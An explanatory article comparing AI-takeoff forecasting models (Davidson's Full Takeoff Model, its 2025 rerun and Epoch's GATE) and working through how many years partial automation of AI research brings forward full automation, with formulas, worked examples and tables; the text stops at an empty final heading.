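# How many years partial automation of AI research takes off the wait for full automation: the models compared

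## What it means for automation to save years

AI research and development (R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. It includes writing code, choosing and running experiments, preparing data and interpreting results. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, though they still fail at some tasks and need people to step in. This is partial automation, in which AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. Full automation means that AI can do every task in a stated domain, which may be coding, AI research as a whole, or all cognitive work.

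Partial automation of AI research brings forward the date of full automation, because AI that helps with research speeds up the development of AI that can help more. Several forecasting models published since 2023 include this effect, with estimates of its size ranging from months to about a decade. The estimates differ partly because they depend on facts about research that nobody has measured well, and partly because forecasters use similar words for different quantities.

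### The feedback loop

R&D feedback is a loop that starts when a more capable AI system takes over more research tasks, or does them faster, and research output rises. The extra research improves software efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computation. In some models it also improves hardware efficiency, which is how much computation a dollar buys. Both gains increase what forecasters call effective compute. Training on more effective compute produces a more capable system, which developers then use for further research.

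Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures physical computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In his illustration, one FLOP used for training with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. He calculates effective compute for the world's largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent. The growth rates of these factors therefore add, and doubling software efficiency raises effective compute as much as doubling the budget. The increases involved are large enough that forecasters usually count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

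Software improvements feed back into AI research faster than hardware improvements do. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use an improved AI system in research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, a software improvement also raises the output of every chip already in use, while a hardware improvement benefits only chips not yet made.

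Automation also has a slower effect through money. More capable AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this can happen across a whole economy or within a single AI company that spends its growing revenue on computation. They think the company-level version is clearly under way.

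Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies some stated quantity. If AI takes over half of a research staff's tasks and keeps pace on them, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the general formula as 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of tasks. Automating a fifth of the work gives an uplift of 1.25, and automating nine tenths gives 10. The tasks left to people limit total output however fast AI does the rest, because the formula assumes that extra work on automated tasks cannot make up for scarce work on the others. Davidson allows some substitution between tasks and so gets larger gains from the same share.

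An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it multiplies. Coding is only part of research labour, and research also needs computation for experiments. The labour share of research is the weight given to human and AI labour relative to that computation. In the simplest standard formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, a labour share of one third means that doubling labour alone raises research output by about 26%. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI has doubled its research labour even though its software is improving only about a quarter faster.

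### From research effort to progress

Most of these models turn research effort into progress with an equation from the economics of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues trace to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. In the notation of Chan and colleagues it reads:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ determines how much adding labour at any one time speeds up improvement; it falls below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how much harder further improvements become as the easier ones are used up.

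Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If both exponents are 1, doubling research labour doubles the growth rate at first, but by the time software quality has doubled, the growth rate is back to its original level unless labour has doubled again. These diminishing returns to research reduce the number of years that any given uplift saves. If β is zero instead, returns don't diminish, and doubling labour doubles the growth rate permanently.

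Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. It is endogenous because technology responds to effort inside the model. With diminishing returns, however, steady growth requires effort that keeps increasing, and before AI could contribute, that increase had to come from outside the model, through more researchers and bigger budgets. With R&D feedback, better technology also increases effort. Under full automation, Chan and colleagues let E rise in direct proportion to A, since better software means more or better automated researchers. Under partial automation, E is human labour multiplied by uplift, and it rises with A only as far as AI takes over more tasks or performs tasks better.

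Much of the writing on the loop deals with the later stage, after AI systems have automated AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, concentrates on how progress would accelerate then. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in human staff or computation, though it appears to be strengthening. A loop well below that strength can still bring full automation forward, because staff and computation are growing anyway and AI's help adds to the effect of that growth.

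### Two runs of one model

Years saved is the date of full automation in a run without feedback, minus the date in a run with it. Both runs must use the same model and differ only in AI's contribution to research.

Suppose full automation requires ten units of progress, and research completes one unit a year. Without any speedup from AI, full automation takes 10 years. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of research once the fifth unit is complete. The first five units still take 5 years, but the last five take only 2.5, so the total is 7.5 years and partial automation has saved 2.5 years.

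If the same doubling comes only after the eighth unit, the total is 9 years and the saving is one year. Even unlimited speed after the eighth unit would save at most two years, because only two years of work remain. Under METR's formula, uplift is modest until AI has taken over a large share of the tasks, so a forecast can include a tenfold speed-up near the end and still show a small saving.

An interval can shrink by fewer years than automation saves, because automation can bring forward the interval's start as well as its end. People still often quote the reduction as the years saved. The best-known interval is takeoff duration, which Davidson measures from when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. In his central scenario, AI automation cuts it from about 12 years to about 5. In the ten-unit journey, where the speed doubles after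 unit five, the stretch from unit eight to unit ten shrinks from two years to one. But full automation arrives 2.5 years earlier, because 1.5 years were saved before that stretch began.

The gap between two different models' dates is also a poor guide to how many years automation saves. Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 of Bio Anchors, the framework by Ajeya Cotra that he built on. Both use the same estimates of how much computation such AI would need. But his model adds speed-ups from AI automation, allows more spending on the biggest training run, and lets developers reach full automation sooner by using vast amounts of computation to run AI systems. The ten years are the combined effect of all three changes, and automation's share can't be worked out from the two dates alone. Dates also differ between versions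 of the same model. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which covers the model behind Davidson's report, gives a median of 2045.

Forecasters commonly run a model many times with randomly drawn settings and report the median date. Subtracting the median date with the feedback from the median date without it does not generally give the median number of years saved. To find that, the forecaster has to run the model with and without the feedback on each set of draws, subtract one date from the other, and take the median of the differences.

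### What "switched off" can mean

The run without feedback sounds simple, but a modeller has to make several choices before running it, and each can change the answer.

One choice a modeller makes is whether to remove AI's help or freeze it. Removing it means people do all the research, while freezing it means AI keeps helping as much as it does today but no more. The two were nearly equivalent when AI contributed little, but they no longer are. METR's note assumes that by January 2026 AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI R&D tasks, which multiplied research labour by 1.33 to 2, at a time when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. That observed growth already includes AI's help, so a modeller who removes AI's contribution but keeps the fivefold growth has unintentionally frozen AI's help instead of removing it.

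In the ten-unit journey, the choice of baseline can double the saving. Suppose the observed speed of one unit a year already includes AI assistance that makes research 25% faster. People alone would manage 0.8 units a year and need 12.5 years. With assistance frozen at today's level, the journey takes 10 years, and with the full feedback (the speed doubling after unit five), it takes 7.5. The saving is 5 years compared with people alone and 2.5 years compared with frozen assistance. Both figures are correct, but the first counts everything AI contributes from now on, while the second counts only the growth in its contribution.

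A modeller can freeze automation by fixing either the share of tasks that AI does or the uplift. If only the share is fixed, developers can still run more and better AI systems on those tasks as computation grows, and in a model with some substitution between tasks, the uplift continues to rise slowly.

Another choice is which parts of the loop to cut. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three places where AI can replace human labour: software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. If only the first is cut, AI can still improve chips and enlarge the economy that pays for them. Cutting all three removes far more, and the years saved then come partly from economic growth as well as from research automation. METR's model has a much narrower loop. Human staff and computation follow fixed schedules set outside the model, and AI can speed up only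 the improvement of software.

A fixed schedule can still include some feedback. If AI companies buy chips with revenue from AI products, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, then a projection of past growth in computation partly reflects that revenue. Because both runs use the same schedule, none of this effect appears in the years saved.

### Different finishing lines

The models also have different endpoints. The Full Takeoff Model runs until AI could automate all cognitive tasks in the world economy profitably and within a year of organisations making it a priority. *GATE* also follows automation through the wider economy. METR's headline date is for 99% automation of AI R&D, because automation in its model approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two models, the timelines model behind its scenario AI 2027 and the later AI Futures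 Model. The nearest milestones in both concern coding.

An AI system that can replace a company's programmers may still be poor at choosing experiments, and one that can do both may be unable to do much of the work in a hospital or a law firm. Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore give different dates, one saying 2030 for coding and the other 2040 for all cognitive work. Comparing the finish dates of two runs within each model partly corrects for this difference, because both runs stop at the same point. But a later end point still gives the feedback more time to act. In the invented example, a doubling of speed after the fifth unit saves 2.5 years if the end point is unit ten, and only 1.5 if it is unit eight.

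## Open Philanthropy's Full Takeoff Model, 2023

Tom Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI programmed it, and readers can change its inputs in the online version, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimates that help from earlier, weaker AI systems brings forward by about six years the date when AI could do all cognitive work.

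### One turn of the loop

At each short time step, the simulation takes the effective compute of the world's largest training run and uses a fixed schedule to convert it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. AI then takes over those tasks, provided there is enough computation to run the necessary copies. Davidson found that this condition rarely matters, because a world with enough chips to train such a system can run an enormous number of copies of it.

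When AI does software research, algorithms improve faster. When it does hardware research, FLOP per dollar grows faster, and when it produces goods and services, it raises GDP, part of which pays for chips. All three increase effective compute, so under the schedule, AI does a larger share of the tasks at the next step.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each of the three activities its own production function, an equation that calculates output from capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation. That output determines how much capital, computation and automation the next step starts with. The number of human workers and the general productivity of the economy follow paths that Davidson set in advance.

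In Davidson's model, the effects of rising investment and AI automation on research inputs multiply. If rising budgets double the inputs to hardware research and AI automation doubles them again, total inputs are four times as large. Automation also adds to the growth rate of spending on training. If it raises GDP growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster.

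### The inputs

Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train an AI to do all cognitive tasks using 2020 algorithms. His best guess is 10^36 FLOP, while the largest training run when he wrote used about 3 × 10^24. The model does not separately represent training data or a new kind of algorithm that changes what computation can achieve.

The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, so the 20% threshold is 10^32. The model's code calculates the other thresholds from those for 20% and 100%. With the best-guess inputs, the threshold is roughly 4 × 10^30 for 5% of tasks and roughly 5 × 10^33 for half of them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model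 Dec 2025 Update* (2025), GATE models automation with the same kind of gap.

The evidence for 4 OOMs is weak, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs, might cross the gap. Correlations between brain size and IQ in humans suggest about 2. He also argues that if companies have to reorganise a whole workflow before AI can do any of it, AI that is useful enough to do 20% of tasks may be nearly good enough to do them all.

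He estimated the effect of research on progress by fitting semi-endogenous growth equations to past data. In these equations, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. The software figure depends on an estimate of past spending that he calls shaky, and on his assumption that algorithms for general AI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years. Most measurements in narrower domains gave a doubling time of one to two years. He reckons assuming faster progress would bring the date forward by two to five years.

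With these numbers, diminishing returns strongly limit the feedback. If AI permanently doubles the amount of software research done each year, cumulative research eventually reaches twice what it would have been, which puts software 1.25 doublings ahead. Davidson expects one doubling every 2.2 years once investment has surged, so that lead equals a little under three years of software progress. AI saves more time only if its contribution keeps increasing. Hardware responds more in the long run, but more slowly. Annual spending was about 5% of the accumulated total, so even a doubled budget takes many years to double that total.

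### How much automation multiplies output

When AI takes over a share x of tasks, output rises for two reasons. The first, on which METR's formula is based, is that people concentrate on the remaining tasks while AI keeps pace on the others. This multiplies the output of every task by 1/(1 − x), which is the minimum increase in Davidson's model.

The second gain comes from running more AI than is needed to keep pace. Extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the others. The size of this effect depends on a parameter, rho (ρ), which measures how easily one task's output can substitute for another's. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, based on economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant. At that value, the maximum gain with unlimited AI labour is 1/(1 − x)^3.

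The exponent comes from the production function. Total output is Y = [∫ y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where y is the output of each task and the integral runs over all tasks. Because ρ is negative, a task with unlimited output contributes nothing to the integral. The remaining tasks, a share 1 − x of the total, each have output 1/(1 − x), so Y = (1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1). Setting ρ to −0.5 gives an exponent of −3.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output if AI only keeps pace with people | Output with unlimited AI labour |
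|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The choice of formula makes little difference at 20% automation but changes the answer sixteenfold at 75%. Where the answer falls within each range depends on how much computation is used to run AI researchers. Davidson expects this to be a lot, and lets the share of the world's computation used for AI software research rise quickly to about 20%.

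The same arithmetic applies to research as to GDP, but other parts of the model limit the gains. Machines and equipment do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive tasks, with no additional capital, would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the model treats computation for experiments as the equivalent of capital. The multipliers also describe only the immediate boost to a year's research. If the gap is wide, research becomes harder while AI is still crossing it, so the multipliers overstate the gain.

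Davidson also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do 40% of research tasks. At 40%, the formulas give a boost of 1.7 to 4.6, so research may be well above its normal speed when takeoff officially begins.

### Takeoff with automation off and on

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if developers built increasingly capable systems but used them only for demonstrations. Human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first. Part of that growth comes from devoting a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to one run, which can't continue indefinitely. When it stops, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The average is about 0.5, so crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about 8 years.

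That calculation left out several bottlenecks. When Davidson simulated human investment in the full model, still without AI automation, takeoff took about 12 years. Adding automation shortened it to about 5 years, a reduction of about 7. Comparing the 5 years with the simpler calculation's 8 would understate the effect of automation, because the two calculations also treat human investment differently.

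Automation shortens takeoff by a factor of roughly 2.5, and a footnote in Davidson's summary reproduces this figure with a simple calculation. Let x be the share of the journey still to go, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last fraction f of the journey takes a time f. With automation, speed is 1/x, so it doubles when half the journey remains and increases tenfold when a tenth remains. The last fraction then takes f²/2, which is shorter by a factor of 2/f. Takeoff is the last 80% of the journey, so f is 0.8 and the factor is 2.5.

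If AI's share of tasks grows in step with distance, a speed of 1/x is the minimum formula from the table. The footnote's calculation leaves out diminishing returns, limits from experiments and the extra gain from unlimited AI labour. Its agreement with the simulation suggests that these three roughly cancel at Davidson's best-guess settings, but there is no reason to expect that at other settings.

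In the footnote's model, nearly all the time automation saves falls within takeoff. Automation cuts the first fifth of the journey, before takeoff starts, from 0.2 units of time to 0.18, and the remaining 80% from 0.8 units to 0.32. If 0.8 units correspond to Davidson's 12 years, takeoff shrinks to 4.8 years and full automation arrives 7.5 years earlier in total. This conversion is rough, but it gives an idea of what otherwise identical runs of the full model with and without automation might show.

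Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5. Every run included automation, so the spread reflects uncertainty about takeoff length and gives no range for the years automation saves. The runs do show when automation has its effect, and the table gives each quantity's median doubling time at various points before AI could do all cognitive tasks.

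| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Five years before full automation, software and hardware are improving only slightly faster than they were five years earlier. One year before full automation, they together add about 2.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. In the simple calculation, human investment alone would take more than six years to add that much. (Davidson took the median of each quantity separately, so the medians don't describe a single run.) Most of the saving comes from the last year or two, when AI is doing most research tasks, so it depends on the part of the automation schedule that had the least evidence in 2023.

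### The investment surge

In the model, investors "wake up" to the economic potential of AI and budgets start growing faster. Davidson's summary places this wake-up at the point when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, according to the main text, or 3%, according to a footnote. Before wake-up, human labour in software research grows by about 20% a year and the inputs to hardware research by about 4%. Afterwards they grow by 25% and 17%, and the largest training run starts to use a rapidly rising share of the world's chips.

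The 8-year estimate leaves out automation but still includes the surge in investment. It uses growth rates from after wake-up, on the reasoning that impressive demonstrations could attract the money even if nobody used the systems. The 12-year estimate appears to include the surge too, since Davidson describes it as the same kind of estimate with human investment modelled more carefully.

Both runs include the investment surge, so the years saved don't include its effect, even though AI's own progress triggers it. Measuring how much sooner full automation comes because of everything earlier AI systems cause, including investors' enthusiasm, would require a comparison run with neither the feedback nor the surge. Full automation would come later in that run, so the number of years saved would be larger.

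By contrast, automation's effect on GDP is one of the effects Davidson switches off. It seems to be the smallest of the three channels. One year before full automation, world output is doubling every 0.7 years, which adds about 0.4 OOMs a year to what the world can spend on chips, compared with 2.5 OOMs a year from software and hardware. Davidson thinks even this growth is too fast, because the model deploys new AI systems throughout the economy without delay.

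### The effect on the date

The figure of about six years comes from Davidson's comparison of his model with Cotra's Bio Anchors. He lists the reasons his model gives earlier dates and estimates the effect of the two most important. Systems short of full automation account for about six years, because they speed up software and hardware progress and raise the GDP that pays for chips. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on a single training run accounts for about two years. His summary doesn't give the two dates used to calculate either number.

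The six-year figure is slightly lower than the model implies. In the best-guess scenario, automation shortens takeoff by about seven years and cannot delay its start, so full automation should arrive at least seven years earlier than in an otherwise identical run without it. The difference could come from rounding or from the comparison with Bio Anchors, which projects hardware progress from past trends instead of research spending. A fair reading of the best-guess scenario is that R&D feedback and the GDP channel together save six to eight years.

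That saving is relative to research done almost entirely by people, because Davidson judged in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

His summary also compares the two frameworks directly, for three levels of difficulty:

| Training requirement, 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date | Shift Davidson lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
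| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

In the last row, Davidson lists a shift of 8 years, but the dates beside it are 12 years apart, so either the shift or one of the dates is wrong.

The 6-year shift in the table's middle row is a net figure, and it measures something different from the 6 years that Davidson attributes to earlier AI systems. It includes the roughly 2 years from faster-growing training budgets, and it subtracts the effect of other features that make his model slower than Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors also forecasts "transformative AI", whereas Davidson forecasts AI for all cognitive tasks, which he treats as requiring ten times as much effective compute. The table therefore understates how much his assumptions bring forward any single milestone.

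Letting AI systems think for longer brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about another 5 years. A system often performs better when it can, for instance, produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to mathematics problems and selecting among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, they would have enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting system, so they could instead do a smaller training run and make up the difference with thinking time. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs.

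This trade between training and running computation lowers the requirement for full automation whether or not AI helps with research. It isn't R&D feedback, so it belongs in the runs with and without that feedback.

Davidson's estimates suggest that automation by earlier AI systems accounts for perhaps half of the ten years between the two frameworks' median dates, 2043 and 2053. He attributes 6 years to earlier AI systems, 2 to larger budgets and 5 to longer thinking, for a total of 13 before subtracting the features that slow the model down. The total needn't equal ten, because the three effects describe the best-guess scenario, while the two dates are medians over many sampled inputs.

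### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

How a wider effective FLOP gap, the distance from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%, affects the date of full automation depends on what stays fixed. Davidson holds the difficulty of full automation constant, at 10^36 FLOP for example. Widening the gap from 4 to 6 OOMs then lowers the 20% threshold from 10^32 to 10^30. Takeoff lasts longer, but full automation comes sooner because useful AI arrives earlier and helps with more of the research needed to get there.

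Experimenting with the model, Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter in this way delays full automation by three years. The footnote's simple model gives almost the same ratio. In that model, AI goes from doing no tasks to doing all of them over a stretch that would take G years at the normal speed of progress. Automation halves that time, saving G/2 years. Takeoff, the last 80% of the stretch, takes 0.32G years with automation. Shortening takeoff by two years therefore means reducing G by 6.25 years, which reduces the saving by about 3.1 years.

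The gap therefore affects the number of years saved more than the speed of the final phase does. Davidson concludes that full automation will probably arrive before 2060 unless the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow. With a wide gap, AI that notably accelerates research becomes possible much earlier, even if full automation is very difficult.

Part of this result comes from how the code spaces the thresholds below 20%, which is in proportion to the gap between 20% and full automation. If a user raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 and leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32, the threshold for 5% falls more than tenfold, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. It isn't obvious why making the last tasks harder should make the first ones easier. Davidson argues that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above 20%, they probably do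 below it as well. The spacing affects the exact size of the effect but not the main argument, that a lower 20% threshold gives AI longer to help.

The result also assumes that the gap can widen while everything else stays the same. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make them worse bottlenecks, which in the model means a lower ρ. If ρ is −1.25, the exponent in the maximum formula falls from 3 to 1.8, and automating half of all tasks multiplies output by at most 3.5 instead of 8. With that value, a gap of 7 OOMs and no trade between training and thinking time, the model gives a slower takeoff and later full automation. This isn't a clean test, because removing the trade by itself delays full automation by about 5 years. But it shows that a slower takeoff need not go with earlier full automation when several inputs change together.

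### Which inputs matter most

Davidson varied each input between a conservative and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked the most important for takeoff speed as follows:

1. The training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
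6. How far tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training.

This ranking is for the length of takeoff, and a ranking for years saved could differ. A higher training requirement, for example, delays both the run with feedback and the run without it. The third to sixth inputs affect the years saved more directly, because they determine how much research AI adds and how much progress that research produces.

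The most relevant criticism concerns the model's parallel penalty, which works like the exponent λ in the standard research equation. To allow for duplicated effort, the model raises each year's research output to a power below 1 before adding it to the cumulative total. With the default power of 0.7, ten times the research in a year counts as five times. In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter argues for a much heavier penalty, because competing companies and governments keep their work secret and many investors can't tell good projects from bad. Lowering the power to 0.1 moves his best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

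At a power of 0.1, ten times the research in a year counts as only 1.26 times as much. This penalty nearly eliminates the research part of the feedback, and the resulting five-year delay is close to the six years that Davidson attributes to earlier AI systems. Kannegieter doesn't discuss this match, and it is only suggestive, because the penalty also weakens the effect of hiring more people, which exaggerates the delay, and leaves the effect of GDP on chip spending in place, which reduces it.

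A commenter on Kannegieter's review found that the same change adds two years with the model's aggressive inputs and three with the commenter's own. Kannegieter accepted this, explaining that there is less to delay when the model reaches full automation as early as 2027. The commenter also questioned whether the penalty should apply to AI assistance. If AI automates coding, and coding is half of the research cycle, the same number of researchers work twice as fast without adding parallel projects, so there is no new duplication to penalise. This objection is stronger for tools that help existing researchers than for large numbers of AI systems doing research by themselves, which produce most of the model's speed-up.

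Kannegieter also expects automation to raise GDP less than Davidson assumes, which would leave less money for chips and research. In an exchange with Davidson, he agreed that investment can still grow without GDP growth if AI takes a larger share of GDP. This dispute matters less for the years saved than the one about parallel work, because GDP growth contributes little compared with software and hardware research.

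Davidson acknowledges other omissions that would reduce the saving. In the model, new AI systems start work as soon as they exist, and people move at once from the tasks AI takes over to those that remain. Delays in either would postpone the help from partial automation. He expects these delays to be short in AI research, where there are no customers to persuade, there is little regulation, and AI usually takes over only part of a job. Allowing for such delays and for unmodelled work such as gathering data, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations. New kinds of tasks that AI can't do may also appear. He suggests representing them with a lower ρ, which reduces the benefit of each step of automation.

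### The 2025 rerun

By early 2025, AI developers were increasing effective compute much faster than Davidson had expected. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, a 2025 rerun of the model, used Epoch's newer estimates that physical computation for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates increased effective compute roughly twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. The change moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

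The rerun's second, more debatable change was to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Applying the model's usual schedule from that starting point puts the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The average across a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario is about 2030.

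All of these dates come from runs with feedback. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* puts "crunch time", the years between society waking up to AI and full automation, at 2 to 3 years with the new inputs and 4 years without them. Automation is on in both cases, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of feedback.

A footnote to the central scenario estimates that even without help from earlier systems, AI trained in 2029 in data centres costing about $50 billion would have about 5 × 10^31 effective FLOP, enough for nearly full automation. By this estimate, feedback from earlier systems brings the date forward by only one to two years. The scenarios use a spreadsheet that ignores AI's help with research until about the last year, so this figure doesn't come from comparing two runs of the model. The rerun's threshold is also four times higher than the footnote's figure for effective FLOP.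 At the rerun's growth rates, reaching that threshold without feedback would take another half-year to a year, which would increase the saving by the same amount.

The saving is smaller than Davidson's mainly because the wait is shorter. At twelvefold growth a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes less than four years to close without help from AI, compared with 12 years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. Applying the same 2.5-fold speed-up to four years saves a little over two years.

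## Epoch's GATE model, 2025

In March 2025, two years after Davidson's report, Epoch AI released GATE, the "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model". It keeps Davidson's premise that larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and places it inside the kind of growth model that economists use for whole economies. It leaves out his task-by-task automation of research, so AI in GATE never works as a researcher. AI speeds up its own development only by raising the economy's output, because some of the extra output pays for chips and research.

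### A dollar's path through the model

GATE has three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into output.

World output starts at $110 trillion a year and has five uses: consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research, and software research. At the start, a dollar spent on chips buys hardware that can perform about 10^18 FLOP a year. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. Research spending makes hardware or software more efficient.

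The chips either train AI or run it. All the training computation goes into a single continuous run, and AI can do more tasks as that run grows. The computation for running AI supplies what *GATE* calls digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. At the starting price, a dollar's worth of chips can run a thousand digital workers on the easiest task, while one digital worker on the hardest task would need a million dollars' worth, even after AI had learned to do that task.

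Digital and human workers together make up the economy's labour. As in Davidson's model, people by default immediately move to the tasks that AI can't do, and a shortage of labour on those tasks limits total output. Labour combines with capital to produce output, and part of that output goes back into chips and research.

### From computation to automated tasks

The share of tasks that AI can do depends on C, the effective compute of the training run, which the model adjusts upwards because AI can do more when it thinks for longer. With logarithms to base ten, the share f is:

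- f = f₀, if C is at most T/10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ)/Δ, if C is between T/10^Δ and T
- f = 1, if C is above T

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that AI can already do, T is the requirement for full automation, and Δ is the effective FLOP gap, which Epoch took from Davidson. Full automation covers every economically useful task, physical as well as cognitive, a more distant end point than Davidson's.

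Epoch AI found that the settings for T, Δ and the returns to research matter most to the results. The defaults most relevant to the feedback are:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for full automation (T) | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Gap, as a share of the distance from the largest 2025 training run to T | 55%, or about 6 OOMs | 40% to 80% |
| Response of research progress to spending (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 |
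| Steepness of the cost of adding chips quickly (χ) | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Ease of substituting one task for another (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |

*GATE* takes its requirement for full automation from Cotra's Bio Anchors. It offers only what it calls weak evidence for the gap. It places the start of further automation near 10^30.5 effective FLOP, based on forecasts that AI could automate many more tasks within a decade and on about five orders of magnitude of growth in computation over that decade.

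With these defaults, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and each further order of magnitude inside the gap adds about 15 percentage points. Extra thinking time can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. Even so, the training run has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can do any more tasks, and by about 8.3 orders of magnitude before it can do them all. During that first 200-fold growth, which is more than a quarter of the total in orders of magnitude, automation adds little to the money available for chips and research.

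### The planner and the 2034 date

A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker in charge of the whole economy, chooses how to divide output among its five uses and how to divide chips between training and running AI. The planner aims to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. The model has no companies, prices or competitors. The software starts with a guess at the planner's choices for every year and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the household's welfare.

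In the basic version, the planner knows from the start how much computation full automation will require and how much it will be worth, whereas Davidson's investors increase their spending when they see what AI can do. According to the launch post for *GATE*, the planner under default settings immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. That is more than sixty times the default starting budgets for chips, hardware research and software research, which total about $305 billion, and the planner spends it before automation has paid for any of it. Epoch calls this result unrealistic, partly because the model assumes that AI can replace people in every task without additional equipment such as robots.

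The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that GATE's median settings give 2034 as the date of artificial general intelligence, which in GATE means AI that can do all tasks. Since the simulation begins in 2025, the largest training run would have to grow a little more than eightfold a year to meet that date. This is slower than the twelvefold annual growth in the 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, so the date doesn't by itself imply strong feedback from automation. The date depends heavily on the planner's early spending, which would occur even if automation had not yet increased output.

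Epoch AI presents GATE's outputs, including its dates, as conditional on the assumptions a user chooses rather than as its own forecasts, and considers the numbers much less reliable than the general patterns. In the launch post, Epoch gives only a loose date, saying that even under conservative assumptions the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

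### Research measured in dollars

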